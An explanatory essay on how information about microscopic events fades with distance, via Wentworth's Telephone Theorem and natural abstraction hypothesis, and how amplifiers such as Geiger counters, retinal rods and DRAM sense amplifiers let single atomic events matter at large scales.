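# How Agents Make Microscopic Detail Matter at Large Distances

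## Why microscopic detail usually stays local

Microscopic detail is any fact about a system at the scale of atoms, electrons or single molecules, such as whether one nucleus has decayed or which way one air molecule is moving. A cup of coffee contains more such facts than anyone could write down, and nearly all of them matter only inside the cup. Only a few large-scale quantities, like how warm the coffee is and how strongly it smells, affect the other side of the room. Likewise, an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge without knowing where each iron atom is.

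John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has built a theory of concepts on this pattern. He treats a concept such as "temperature" or "tree" as a summary, a small set of quantities that holds all the information about a thing that is relevant elsewhere. Physics determines which information reaches distant places, so very different minds should end up with much the same concepts.

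People and the machines they build seem to be an exception. A laboratory can wire a detector to an alarm so that the decay of one nucleus triggers the evacuation of a building. Whether such devices undermine Wentworth's theory depends on the argument for it, which draws on information theory (the mathematics of messages and noise) and chaos theory.

### Information along a chain

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is how much knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another, measured in bits. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how uncertain X is, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a bad phone line, so that the listener hears the wrong face one time in ten. The listener's uncertainty falls from 1 bit before the call to about 0.47 bits after it,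 so the call delivers about 0.53 bits. A perfect line would deliver 1 bit, and a line that gave the wrong face half the time would deliver none.

A layer, or Markov blanket, is a set of variables that separates a system from everything further away, so that all information between the two passes through it. The physical world is full of layers because interactions are local, so nothing affects a distant object without affecting something in between. In Wentworth's example, someone tries to judge a toaster's temperature with a thermometer in the air across the kitchen. Everything that happens in the thin shell of air next to the toaster forms one layer, the shell just outside it forms the next, and so on to the thermometer. Layers can also lie in time. If someone seals a box at noon and opens it at one o'clock, the inside of the box during that hour interacts with the rest of the world only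 through the walls and through the box's contents at those two moments.

Call the source M0 and the successive layers M1, M2, M3 and so on. Each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. For any such chain

I(M0;M1) ≥ I(M0;M2) ≥ I(M0;M3) ≥ …

This is the data processing inequality. Everything M2 contains about the source came through M1, so M1 and M2 together give no more information about the source than M1 alone. M2 by itself therefore cannot give more than M1. The information lost from M1 to M2 is I(M0;M1|M2), which is what M1 would still add for someone who already had M2.

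The air near the thermometer is cooler than the toaster, but an observer who knows how air cools with distance can correct for the difference. An unpredictable draught destroys some information about the toaster's temperature, and no later processing can recover it.

In the coin example, the losses add up quickly. If the listener phones a third person over an equally bad line, the information about the toss falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32, and after another call to 0.20. The tenth person in the chain, nine calls from the toss, has only about 0.013 bits. *Molecular communication in one-dimensional channels with active transport and crowding* (2024) simulates a physical version, in which molecules travel from a transmitter to a relay and then to a receiver. At every system size simulated, the relay shared more information with the transmitter than the receiver did. This result was a check on the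 simulation, since the inequality is a theorem.

Some chains lose information far more slowly. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, compare two kinds, both of which eventually lose all of it. In chains of discrete channels, where each relay passes on one of a fixed set of symbols, information decays exponentially, as with the coin. In chains where the relays have a limit on average power and each link adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, it decays only like log log n / log n, where n is the number of relays. If that formula held as an exact proportion, the millionth relay would still have about two thirds of the information that the thousandth had.

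### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line and compare the final version with the original. Wentworth published a theorem in 2021 that treats the physical world like this game. Roughly, information that passes through many layers either disappears or is carried by deterministic constraints, which are quantities that take exactly the same value in one layer and the next. In telephone, the length of the message would be such a quantity if every player always kept it the same, even while getting the words wrong.

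The proof starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that I(M0;Mn) never rises as n grows. Because these values are finite and cannot be negative, they converge to a limit, so the loss between neighbouring layers approaches zero.

Now take the ideal case, two neighbouring layers with no loss at all between them. The loss equals I(M0;Mn|Mn+1), so Mn has nothing to add for someone who has Mn+1. Mn+1 also has nothing to add for someone who has Mn, because everything it holds about the source came from there. The two layers must therefore support the same beliefs about the source:

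P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | Mn+1)

for every pair of values that can occur together.

Let fn(Mn) be that shared belief, the full list of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible states of the source after seeing layer n. The equation above becomes fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1), a deterministic constraint between the two layers. Someone who knows these probabilities can learn nothing more about the source from layer n. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works through this argument line by line for variables with finitely many values and proves the converse: if two layers share a quantity of this sort, they hold equal information about the source. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, treats the general case, in which the losses only approach zero and the functions fn converge to a limit instead of matching exactly at any finite layer.

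For example, suppose the source is two coins, and each relay copies the first coin perfectly and the second with a one-in-ten chance of error. The first relay holds 1.53 bits about the source, the second 1.32, and the tenth 1.008, and the amount approaches 1 bit as the relays continue. The bit that survives is the state of the first coin, which is the deterministic constraint. In the limit, fn gives certainty about the first coin and even odds on the second.

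Many noisy copies sent in parallel can also preserve information, because their average may be stable even if no single copy is exact. The theorem doesn't limit how much information survives, and *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* illustrates this with chains that preserve everything.

Wentworth's main physical example is a sealed box of gas. A litre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing each one takes three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers in all. Here the layers are snapshots of the gas at successive moments. The energy, number of molecules and volume are the same in every snapshot, and these three quantities are what a later observer can still use to predict the gas. Physicists and engineers settled on the same quantities, or equivalents such as temperature and pressure, to describe gases.

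In classical physics, however, the molecules of an isolated gas follow deterministic, reversible laws. A complete and exact snapshot fixes every earlier and later one, so a chain of exact snapshots loses no information. The theorem would still be true, but it would be useless because 1.5 × 10²³ numbers would survive. It is easier to see why only three survive in practice with fewer and larger particles.

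### Ten collisions on a billiard table

Picture an ideal table on which the balls are perfect spheres and lose no energy to friction or in collisions. The balls stand in a straight row, each with radius R and with a clear gap L between neighbours. A player shoots the first ball along the row, but the shot is off by a tiny angle Δθ. By the time the ball has crossed the gap it has drifted sideways by about L × Δθ. It therefore hits the next ball slightly off centre. The struck ball leaves along the line joining the two centres, which are 2R apart at contact, so its direction is off by about

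Δθ × L / 2R.

The second ball does the same to the third, and each collision multiplies the error by L/2R again. For balls with a radius of 2.85 cm, about that of a pool ball, and gaps of 20 cm, the factor is 20/5.7, or roughly 3.5. Ten collisions multiply the error by about 280,000.

Suppose a superhumanly good player's first shot is off by one ten-thousandth of a degree. Over the first 20 cm the ball drifts about a third of a micrometre, less than a wavelength of visible light. After nine collisions the error is about 8 degrees, and after ten it is about 28 degrees, enough for the ball to miss the next one in the row. Errors would grow even faster if the collisions were glancing rather than nearly head-on.

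This can happen even without a bad shot. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* gives an estimate by the physicist Michael Berry that after six or seven collisions, the gravity of the people standing round the table determines where the balls go. In the row of balls above, a 60 kg spectator a metre away bends the path of a slowly rolling ball by less than a billionth of a radian. That deflection grows 3.5-fold with each collision, so it takes about sixteen collisions to matter. If it grew 30-fold, which requires long runs between collisions or glancing hits, six would be enough. Molecules are far more sensitive than billiard balls because they travel many times their own width between collisions. In Berry's estimate for a gas, uncertainty about a single electron makes the molecules' motion unpredictable after about 60 collisions. Gizmodo gives the time for this as milliseconds,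 but a molecule of ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so 60 collisions take around ten billionths of a second.

The collisions are deterministic, so they destroy no information. Someone who knew the final positions and velocities exactly could work backwards to the first shot. The angle of that shot can be written as a number with endless digits, of which a good measurement gives only the leading ones. Each collision makes the large-scale outcome depend on digits about 1.8 binary places further along, so after ten collisions the ball's direction depends on digits about 18 binary places beyond those that mattered at the start. After a hundred collisions, predicting the direction as well as before would take 54 more decimal places of the original angle. The observer still knows the leading digits, but they now give information about fine relations among many later positions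 and velocities, and almost none about any single one.

The simplest example of information about a relation between things involves two fair coins. Both are tossed in secret, and someone announces only whether they match. The announcement leaves the odds for the first coin even, but anyone who also sees the second coin can work out the first. Not knowing the second coin makes the information about the first unusable, and a box of gas has an enormous number of unknowns.

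Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, describes the same process geometrically. Each possible state of a system is a point on a map called phase space, and a measurement narrows the state down to a small patch. Under chaotic motion, the patch's area stays exactly the same, by Liouville's theorem, so the amount of uncertainty never changes. But the patch's boundary grows exponentially and sends tendrils all over the map. Berry's example is Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. The patch's boundary grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 100 days, so after ten years it is about 7 × 10¹⁵ times longer. An observer who sees the map only at ordinary resolution then finds a tendril in every region and knows nothing about which way the moon is facing.

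Berry qualifies the popular claim that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty. Strictly speaking, an isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic, because Planck's constant limits how fine the tendrils can get. Berry estimates that an isolated Hyperion would begin to depart from its chaotic tumbling after about 37 years. The real Hyperion keeps tumbling chaotically because sunlight keeps hitting it, and a single photon's impact is enough to scramble the quantum effects that would calm the motion.

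This also resolves the puzzle about the gas. No real box is isolated, because its walls jostle and people walk past outside. Each disturbance adds a little untracked noise, which chaos spreads through every molecule within moments. Successive snapshots of a real gas therefore form a noisy chain to which the Telephone Theorem applies strongly. Information about energy, molecule number and volume survives because collisions do not magnify errors in these quantities. If an observer's estimate of the gas's energy is off by one per cent today, and the box is well insulated, the estimate will be off by about one per cent tomorrow.

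### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Information at a distance is the information about a system that survives passage through many layers. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information relevant far away is much smaller than the system itself for most physical systems, and these small summaries are the concepts people typically use. Wentworth also proposes that a wide variety of minds, human or artificial, will learn to use approximately the same concepts. This matters to Wentworth because, if it is true, an AI system trained on the physical world would already have concepts close to human ones, and people could specify what they want in terms the system shares.

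The mechanisms described so far make the first part plausible. Interactions are local, so information has to cross many layers. Most layers add noise, and chaos amplifies even small amounts of it. The world could have worked differently. Wentworth asks readers to imagine a universe that works like a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that changing any one bit changes the output beyond recognition. Making any prediction in such a universe would require nearly complete information about it.

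The rotation speed of a turning gear is a good example of information that does reach distant places, and *Natural Abstractions* uses it to explain redundancy. One can work out the speed from any small patch of the gear by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the distance to the axle, so the information is available in many places. The thermal jiggling of a single atom is available only at that atom. Different minds studying the gear may attend to its speed, mass or temperature, but hardly any will track that jiggling.

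The Telephone Theorem does not show that the summaries are small, but Wentworth has some separate evidence that they are. He took two regions of 110 variables each, far apart in a randomly wired network with linear rules and Gaussian noise, and found that the statistical connection between them had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. People have no everyday concepts for pieces of a random network, so this result is little evidence about whether the summaries match human concepts. Linear networks also leave out chaos, and Wentworth's plan to extend the method to chaotic systems by linear approximation failed because one cannot tell what chaos will wipe out by looking at a small region. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* mentions two further experiments that were not written up. An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid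 of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, basically did not work, but a similar attempt on an image-generating neural network worked quite well.

*Natural Latents* (2025) is the current formal work on the second part, the convergence of different minds. It deals with a quantity that accounts for everything several observable parts of the world have in common and that can be determined from any one of those parts alone. The rotation speed of the gear comes close to meeting both conditions. According to the paper, conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's concept will translate into another's. The argument that they will lead most minds to such concepts is looser. A mind with too little capacity has reason to keep only what links its observations, and a mind that cannot trust any single observation has reason to keep what many of them agree on.

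The strongest statement of where these concepts come from is Wentworth's reply to a reader who worried that whoever builds the simulated world and its observer would build human habits of thought into them. Wentworth answered that information at a distance, like energy conservation, is more a property of the universe than of the observer. Aliens with a very different style of physics would still have to respect energy conservation, at least implicitly, or their predictions would fail. Wentworth expects abstractions to constrain their predictions in the same way.

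### Amplifiers, agents and two questions

An amplifier is a device or process that uses a separate store of energy to let a small difference control a much larger one. Its gain is the ratio of output to input. A public-address system in which a one-milliwatt signal controls 100 watts of sound has a power gain of 100,000, and nearly all of the energy comes from the wall socket.

By the data processing inequality, an amplifier's output can hold no more information about the source than its input did. But an amplifier can protect information from noise that comes later. Take a signal that typically varies by 1 unit, on a line that adds random noise of 10 units. If both follow bell curves, the far end receives about 0.007 bits per reading. With an ideal amplifier with a gain of 1,000 at the near end, the far end receives about 6.6 bits. The additional information was already present at the source,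 but without the amplifier the line's noise would have obscured it.

The row of billiard balls also turns small differences into large ones, but it amplifies them all at once, including the player's error and the pull of each spectator. A variable X influences another variable Y if Y would have been different had X been different, whether or not anyone can learn X from Y. A channel is a physical route by which Y carries mutual information about X, so that someone who sees Y learns something about X. A spectator's position has a decisive influence on where the sixteenth ball goes, but nobody can work out that position from the ball.

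An agent is a system that takes in information and acts on it to bring about particular outcomes. People are clear examples, and a thermostat is a borderline one. Agents build amplifiers and control what they respond to. For example, they shield a detector from everything except the particle it is meant to catch, and record what it finds. The particle's arrival can then affect distant events, and people far away can learn of it. Information about a single atom thus appears to reach another city, when it should have vanished within a few layers.

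This raises two questions for Wentworth's theory. The first is whether agents create new channels that carry microscopic detail to places it could not otherwise have reached. If they do, then what matters at a distance depends partly on which agents exist and what they have built. The second question is whether the set of natural concepts would then still be independent of agents.

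## A particle detector that turns one atomic event into a click

When an atom of radium decays inside rock, it emits an alpha particle, a fast cluster of two protons and two neutrons. The particle stops within a tenth of a millimetre and gives the rock less than a trillionth of a joule of heat. The same decay beside a Geiger counter makes a click that everyone in the room can hear.

### From ionisation to the logbook

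The sensing part of the counter is a sealed tube of low-pressure gas, usually neon, with a metal wire along its axis. ORAU's guide *Geiger-Mueller (GM) Tubes* gives the usual voltage between the wire and the tube wall as 800 to 1,200 volts. A particle that enters through a thin window knocks electrons off some of the atoms it passes, leaving positive ions. According to *Proportional counters*, a fast charged particle frees about 100 electrons per centimetre of gas at atmospheric pressure. Collecting these electrons changes the voltage on the electrodes by only a few microvolts, too little for simple electronics to register.

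The electric field in the tube multiplies them. It pulls the electrons towards the wire, and close to the wire an electron picks up enough speed between collisions to knock another electron off the next atom it hits. Those two electrons free two more, and so on. Physicists call this cascade a Townsend avalanche. If each electron frees α new ones per unit of distance, then n electrons free αn dx new ones over a short distance dx. As the lecture notes in Seoul National University's *Gas breakdown and gas filled detectors* (2017) show, this gives

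n = n₀ e^(αx)

where n₀ is the starting number of electrons and e^(αx) is the gain. With an α of 100 per centimetre, one electron becomes about 150 after half a millimetre, 22,000 after one millimetre and nearly 500 million after two. In a real tube α rises towards the wire, because the field does, so the exponent is the sum of α along the electron's path. A single avalanche stops growing at around 10⁸ electrons, because the positive ions left behind weaken the field.

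A Geiger tube gets past this limit by starting more avalanches. Some of the gas atoms that the electrons hit give off ultraviolet light, which frees electrons elsewhere in the tube. Within a few microseconds, avalanches surround the whole wire and produce a billion or more ion pairs. The slow positive ions then collect around the wire and weaken the field until the discharge stops. This happens at about the same point each time, so all the pulses are about the same size.

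A billion electrons carry 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs. If the wire and its connections have a capacitance of 50 picofarads, that charge shifts the voltage by about 3 volts, roughly a million times more than the original electrons could shift it. Electronics then shape the pulse and count it. *Geiger counters*, from France's national institute for nuclear and particle physics (IN2P3), describes the output as a crackle from a loudspeaker, a number on a display, or both. Someone can then write "14:03, one count" in a logbook and read it over the phone to a person in another city.

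The particle only starts the process, and nearly all the energy comes from the power supply. An electronvolt is the energy one electron gains in crossing one volt. Suppose the particle crosses 2 cm of gas at a fifth of atmospheric pressure and frees about 40 electrons, losing roughly 30 electronvolts for each, or about 1,200 in total. The supply then drives a billion electrons across 1,000 volts, which takes a trillion electronvolts, over 800 million times as much. The loudspeaker uses still more energy from the same battery.

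### What the click leaves out

Like any amplifier, the tube adds no information about its source, however high its gain. Suppose an atom has an even chance of decaying within an hour, and half of all decays send the particle away from the tube. A click means the atom decayed, but after an hour of silence there is still a one-in-three chance that it did. On average, listening for the click gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the atom decayed. Making the avalanche a thousand times larger would not change this figure, but surrounding the atom with tubes would raise it towards 1 bit.

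The pulse also omits nearly everything about the particle. If the tube's window is 15 mm wide, a detector that could locate the particle's entry point to a tenth of a millimetre would distinguish about 18,000 positions, which is about 14 bits of information. The Geiger pulse is the same wherever the particle enters, whether it is slow or fast, and whether it frees 40 electrons or 4,000. In any short interval, the tube either produces a pulse or does not. The pulse does show when the particle arrived, though the tube cannot respond to another particle for the next 50 to 100 microseconds.

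Engineers accept this loss because even a single electron then produces a large, simple signal. In *Gas Detectors*, a set of university lecture slides, Cortina (2021) gives the gain in this mode as 10⁸ to 10⁹ and writes, "Information about ionization is lost but sensitivity is high".

### Schrödinger's cat

In 1935 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave the classic example of a device that ties a large outcome to one atom. He imagined a cat shut in a steel box with a Geiger counter and a speck of radioactive material so small that one atom is as likely as not to decay within an hour. If one does, the counter discharges and a relay releases a hammer, which smashes a flask of prussic acid that kills the cat.

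Schrödinger used the example to object to one interpretation of quantum mechanics. The theory describes an unobserved atom after an hour as a superposition, a combination of decayed and undecayed. Applied to the whole box, it gives a combination of a dead cat and a living one, which he thought absurd. The objection depends on the device amplifying the decay through several stages, each with its own store of energy: the counter's power supply, the relay's battery, the raised hammer and the poison. One decay therefore determines the fate of a 4 kg cat, which contains about 4 × 10²⁶ atoms.

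Opening the box reveals very little about the speck, though. If the material is radium-226, which has a half-life of about 1,600 years, or 14 million hours, the speck needs about 14 million atoms to have even odds of a decay within an hour. Whoever opens the box learns one bit, whether any atom decayed. Which atom decayed is a particular detail, a fact about one individual thing. Identifying it would take another 24 bits, which the cat's condition doesn't provide.

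### Copies with no one watching

Niels Bohr held that a measurement of an atomic system ends when an amplifier has left a permanent large-scale mark, such as a spot on a photographic plate. Wojciech Zurek and colleagues have since developed a theory of how such marks form that does not treat the measuring device as a special kind of object. It starts from decoherence, in which contact with air, light and other surroundings suppresses the interference between the parts of a superposition. Some states, called pointer states, survive this contact and leave an imprint on the surroundings.

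Zurek called the theory quantum Darwinism because the states that persist are also the ones that leave many copies of themselves. *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) describes the environment as a witness. People rarely measure an object directly. They catch a small part of the light that has bounced off it, and someone else can catch a different part and reach the same conclusion. Some physicists call this agreement between observers, but not objectivity. *Objective properties from subjective quantum states* suggests that the theory may be "a fully quantum implementation of Bohr's idea" about amplification.

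Zurek's review *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) sets out a theorem that only one kind of fact about a system, the kind that distinguishes its pointer states, can leave many robust copies in the environment.

In a laboratory the environment often touches only the instrument. Tran, Tran and Ho (2026) model this case in *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording*. An apparatus first records which of two states a system is in, and each particle of the environment then interacts only with the apparatus. Each interaction rotates the particle by a fixed angle if the apparatus is in one state and leaves it unchanged if the apparatus is in the other. With an angle of 90 degrees, the model's formula gives at most 0.60 bits about the system from one particle and 0.95 bits from any four. An environment of twenty particles therefore holds five separate and nearly complete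 records. Without noise, the environment ends up with exactly as much readable information as if it had touched the system directly.

Errors matter most before the copying. If the apparatus flips to the wrong state partway through the copying, all the later records share the mistake, and even an observer who collects the entire environment cannot fully correct it. Independent errors in the environment's particles do less damage, because the observer can collect more particles. Similarly, if a stray cosmic ray triggers a Geiger tube, the loudspeaker, the display and the logbook all repeat the false count.

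Tran and colleagues list experiments on the copying process with photons, a defect in diamond and, most recently, superconducting circuits. Copying also happens outside laboratories, with no agent involved. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research who studied under Zurek, calculated with him that when a dust grain could be in either of two places a micrometre apart, sunlight makes about 100 million records of its location in one microsecond.

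Riedel drew the link to Wentworth's theory in a comment on the review *Natural Abstractions*. In his research, Riedel looks for quantities that are recorded in each of many separate regions of space. These resemble Wentworth's redundant quantities, such as the speed of the turning gear. Riedel also mentioned that other physicists had used a quantum version of Markov blankets to make parts of quantum Darwinism precise.

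If the resemblance holds, nature makes some facts available everywhere without anyone's help, such as the positions of dust grains and gears. It does not do this on any useful scale for a decay inside a rock. The counter turns the decay into a changed digit on a display, and the light in the room then spreads that information.

### Single photons in the eye

Animals contain natural amplifiers. The rod cells at the back of the eye, which provide night vision, respond to single photons. According to *Sensory Transduction in Photoreceptors and Olfactory Sensory Neurons*, a molecule of rhodopsin, the light-sensitive molecule in a rod, stays active for about 50 milliseconds after absorbing a photon and switches on about 20 molecules of a second protein. Each of these switches on an enzyme that can break down thousands of molecules of cGMP, a chemical messenger that holds open channels in the cell's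 outer membrane. As cGMP runs low, channels close. *Implications of dimeric activation of PDE6 for rod phototransduction* puts the resulting drop at 4 to 5 per cent of the current that flows through a mammalian rod in the dark. The photon, which carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, only triggers this response, and the energy comes from the cell's metabolism.

Experiments in the 1940s showed that people can report flashes of about five to seven photons. It is much harder to establish whether a person can notice just one, because ordinary light sources, however dim, emit a varying number of photons each time. *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) used a crystal that occasionally splits one photon into a pair. A camera detected one of the pair, which showed that the other was on its way to the eye.

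Three men in their twenties sat in total darkness for 35 to 40 minutes, with their heads held still, before the trials began. In each trial they heard two beeps about 0.8 seconds apart. The photon, if there was one, came with one of the beeps, and they had to choose which and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. They completed 30,767 trials, and in 2,420 of these the camera registered exactly one photon. The men chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of those cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The probability of doing at least that well by luck was 0.0545, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the 242 cases where they gave the highest confidence rating, they were right 60 per cent of the time, and the corresponding probability was 0.001.

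A small margin is to be expected, because the camera sometimes registered a photon when no partner had reached the eye, and the eye loses most of the photons that do reach it. Tinsley and colleagues estimated that only about 6 per cent of the selected trials produced any signal in the retina, so even an ideal observer would score about 53 per cent. A score of 51.6 per cent provides roughly 0.0007 bits of information per trial about which beep came with the photon. People gave about 39 more correct answers than expected from guessing, 24 of them in the high-confidence trials. They did better, at 56 per cent, if another photon had arrived in the previous ten seconds, which the team took as a sign that one photon briefly raises the visual system's gain.

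Holmes, who had worked on single-photon vision with Kwiat, was among the first critics. Holmes, Wang and Kwiat (2017), in *Correspondence*, argued that the data were inconsistent and too few to support the claim. In 2018, after referees pointed out that the critique relied on uncertain estimates of the best possible score, they withdrew it and called the 2016 study the best evidence so far.

Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious challenge in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, which compared nerve signals from macaque retinas with the performance of five people. If the brain received a signal for every photon absorbed, telling a dim flash from darkness would be easier than telling two dim flashes apart, because the random variation in photon numbers grows with brightness. Instead, detecting a flash against darkness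 was harder for the people, and signals from the macaque nerve cells that respond to increases in light showed the same pattern. The best explanation was a threshold in the retina that blocks a signal unless at least two photons arrive close together within a group of about 2,000 rods. A second threshold, beyond the retina, improved the fit to the human results. Kilpeläinen and colleagues also ran a nearly identical version of the 2016 experiment with more trials, and people scored no better than chance, though that result has been reported only in summary.

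Specialists have not settled the matter. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) still treats the 2016 result as a demonstration, while van der Reep and Löffler (2025), in *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments*, treat the question as open. Their model of the eye puts the best target for such tests at 12.6 degrees below the line of sight, with an allowed error of 0.9 degrees. The 2016 photons arrived 23 degrees to the side, where rods are less dense. Their group at Leiden was preparing its own test when Vanderleek interviewed Löffler for *One photon in a sea of darkness* (2025), and he did not know how it would turn out. The threshold and the failed repeat make it more likely that the eye amplifies single photons and then discards most of them. Discarding them helps to filter out false signals, which look the same as the signal from a lone photon.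 A rhodopsin molecule triggers by accident only about once in a thousand years, but the eye has so many of them that false signals arise all the time.

### Jordan's amplifier theory

In the 1930s the German physicist Pascual Jordan, another founder of quantum mechanics, argued that amplification of this sort is what sets living things apart. He reasoned that the random behaviour of single atoms averages out in a stone or a gas, but that a few molecules in a cell direct all the others, so a single quantum event among them could grow until it steered the whole organism. Quantum mechanics gives only the odds of such an event, and Jordan thought this left room for free will. The best evidence for such amplification came from radiation biology, where a single hit on a sensitive spot seemed enough to kill a bacterium or alter a gene.

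The botanist Erwin Bünning and the philosopher Edgar Zilsel both attacked the theory in 1935. The main criticism was that ordinary life processes involve huge numbers of molecules, whose average behaviour is regular, so organisms do not usually depend on single quantum events. Showing that one such event can harm a cell does not show that cells use single events to govern themselves. The theory also has difficulty accounting for free will, because an action amplified from a random event is itself random, and so no closer to being a choice.

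Jordan was right that some atomic events in organisms have large effects. If radiation changes one letter of a cell's DNA and the cell and its descendants go through 30 rounds of division, about a billion cells will have the change. The changed cells double in number as particles do in an avalanche, with food supplying the energy. But such mutations are mostly accidents, and cells have elaborate machinery to repair them. The retina's threshold likewise keeps the brain from being controlled by individual molecules.

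### Choosing what gets out

The builder of a Geiger counter chooses which atomic events it will detect, whereas no one made that choice for Jordan's organisms. Part of the choice is the material of the tube. According to ORAU, a mica window of 1.5 to 2 milligrams per square centimetre lets alpha particles in, while a typical thin metal wall of 30 milligrams per square centimetre admits beta particles (fast electrons) only above about 300,000 electronvolts. Neutrons set off neither kind of tube, because they do not ionise gas. But if the builder coats the inside with boron, the boron absorbs neutrons and gives off alpha particles, which ionise the gas.

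The voltage also affects what the detector can measure. At a lower voltage the gain falls to between 100 and a million, according to Cortina, and the avalanches no longer spread along the wire. The size of the pulse is then proportional to the number of electrons the particle freed, so it gives a measure of the energy the particle left in the gas. A chamber with many wires, each with its own electronics, also shows where the particle passed. The avalanches follow the same law in all these instruments, which differ in what their output shows about the particle.

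Schrödinger's box could be altered in the same way. Suppose its builder spreads the radium evenly over a small plate and covers the left half with a card thick enough to stop the particles. The cat's life then depends only on the atoms on the right. Those on the left decay just as often but cannot release the hammer.

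## A transistor circuit and a stored bit

The discharge in a Geiger tube ends within microseconds. For the count to matter the next day, something must store it, and most laboratories now use computer memory. Computer memory uses transistors, which amplify as the Geiger tube does. Engineers can also wire transistors together so that they clean up a signal each time they pass it on.

### From a small charge to a clean signal

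In the transistors of nearly all digital chips, current flows from one terminal to another through a strip of silicon. A third terminal, called the gate, sits above the strip, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. In the most common type, the strip normally holds too few free electrons to carry much current. A positive charge on the gate pulls electrons into the strip, and current flows until the charge drains off the gate.

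Suppose the gate has a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads and the transistor switches on at 0.7 volts. Switching it on takes 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ coulombs, the charge of about 440 electrons. If the transistor then carries 50 microamps, about 300 million electrons pass through it in a microsecond, or about 700,000 for each electron of charge on the gate. The power supply provides this current, and the insulator stops it from using up the gate's charge, so the ratio keeps growing as long as the gate stays charged.

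A logic gate is a small circuit of such transistors. (The name is unrelated to the gate of a single transistor.) The simplest is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It has two transistors in a row between the power supply and ground, and its output is the point between them. A high input voltage switches on the transistor that leads to ground and switches off the other, so the output falls almost to zero. A low input does the reverse. The output's charge comes from the supply or drains to ground, not from the input, so small errors in the input voltage do not carry over.

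LVTTL, a common standard for 3.3-volt chips, sets the limits. A chip that sends a 0 must put out at most 0.4 volts, and a chip that receives one must accept anything up to 0.8 volts. For a 1, the sender must put out at least 2.4 volts and the receiver must accept anything from 2.0 volts up. In both cases the signal can pick up 0.4 volts of interference on the way and still be read correctly. Engineers call this allowance the noise margin. A 0 that leaves one chip at 0.4 volts and gains 0.3 volts on the wire arrives at 0.7 volts, which still counts as a 0, so an inverter that receives it puts out a clean 1.

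Resetting a noisy signal to the nearest of a few allowed values is called restoration, and it matters most in long chains of stages. If a signal passes through 1,000 stages that each add random noise of about 0.05 volts, the errors add up to about 1.6 volts without restoration, which is half the supply voltage. With restoration, an error survives only if the noise in a single stage exceeds 0.4 volts, eight times its typical size. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of this happening anywhere in the chain is about 6 in 10 trillion.

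The inverter does this because it amplifies unevenly. As the input rises from zero, the output hardly changes at first, then drops steeply over a narrow range around the threshold, then hardly changes again. The circuit therefore magnifies differences near the threshold and shrinks the others, whereas a row of billiard balls magnifies every difference.

### How many electrons hold one bit

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. A transistor connects the capacitor to a long shared wire, the bitline. According to *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025), the capacitor's other side usually sits at half the supply voltage, so one bit value is a positive charge and the other is a negative charge. Whether a positive charge means 1 or 0 varies between cells, depending on which side of an amplifier the bitline connects to.

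A recent cell has a capacitance of about 10 femtofarads and runs at about 1.1 volts, though figures vary by manufacturer. The charges stored for a 1 and a 0 then differ by 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ coulombs, or about 70,000 electrons.

That charge leaks away. Under normal conditions the chip must refresh each cell every 64 or 32 milliseconds, as *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) explains. Reading a cell also drains it, because its charge spreads out along the bitline. If the bitline has five times the capacitance of the cell, its voltage shifts by only about 0.09 volts. *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) describes how a sense amplifier detects this small shift and drives the bitline to a full 1 or 0, which recharges the cell. The sense amplifier is essentially two inverters, each feeding the other. If the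 first puts out a 1, the second puts out a 0, which keeps the first at 1. The opposite arrangement is equally stable, and any starting point in between moves towards one of the two.

The cell could in principle hold much more than one bit. Heat makes the number of electrons on its capacitor vary with a standard deviation of about 40 (in units of charge, √(kTC), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance). An ideal meter could therefore distinguish several hundred levels of charge, or nearly 9 bits. If a refresh circuit tried to preserve all these levels by copying the measured charge back into the cell, each refresh would add a new error of about 40 electrons, and the total error would grow with the square root of the number of refreshes. At one refresh every 64 milliseconds, it would reach 35,000 electrons, half the difference between a 1 and a 0, in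 about 14 hours, making even a single bit unreliable.

Real memory loses about eight of the nine bits at the first refresh and can then keep the other for as long as the power stays on. A bit stored for a year goes through about 490 million refreshes. By the end of the first refresh, the exact number of electrons the cell started with and their positions have no traceable effect on anything.

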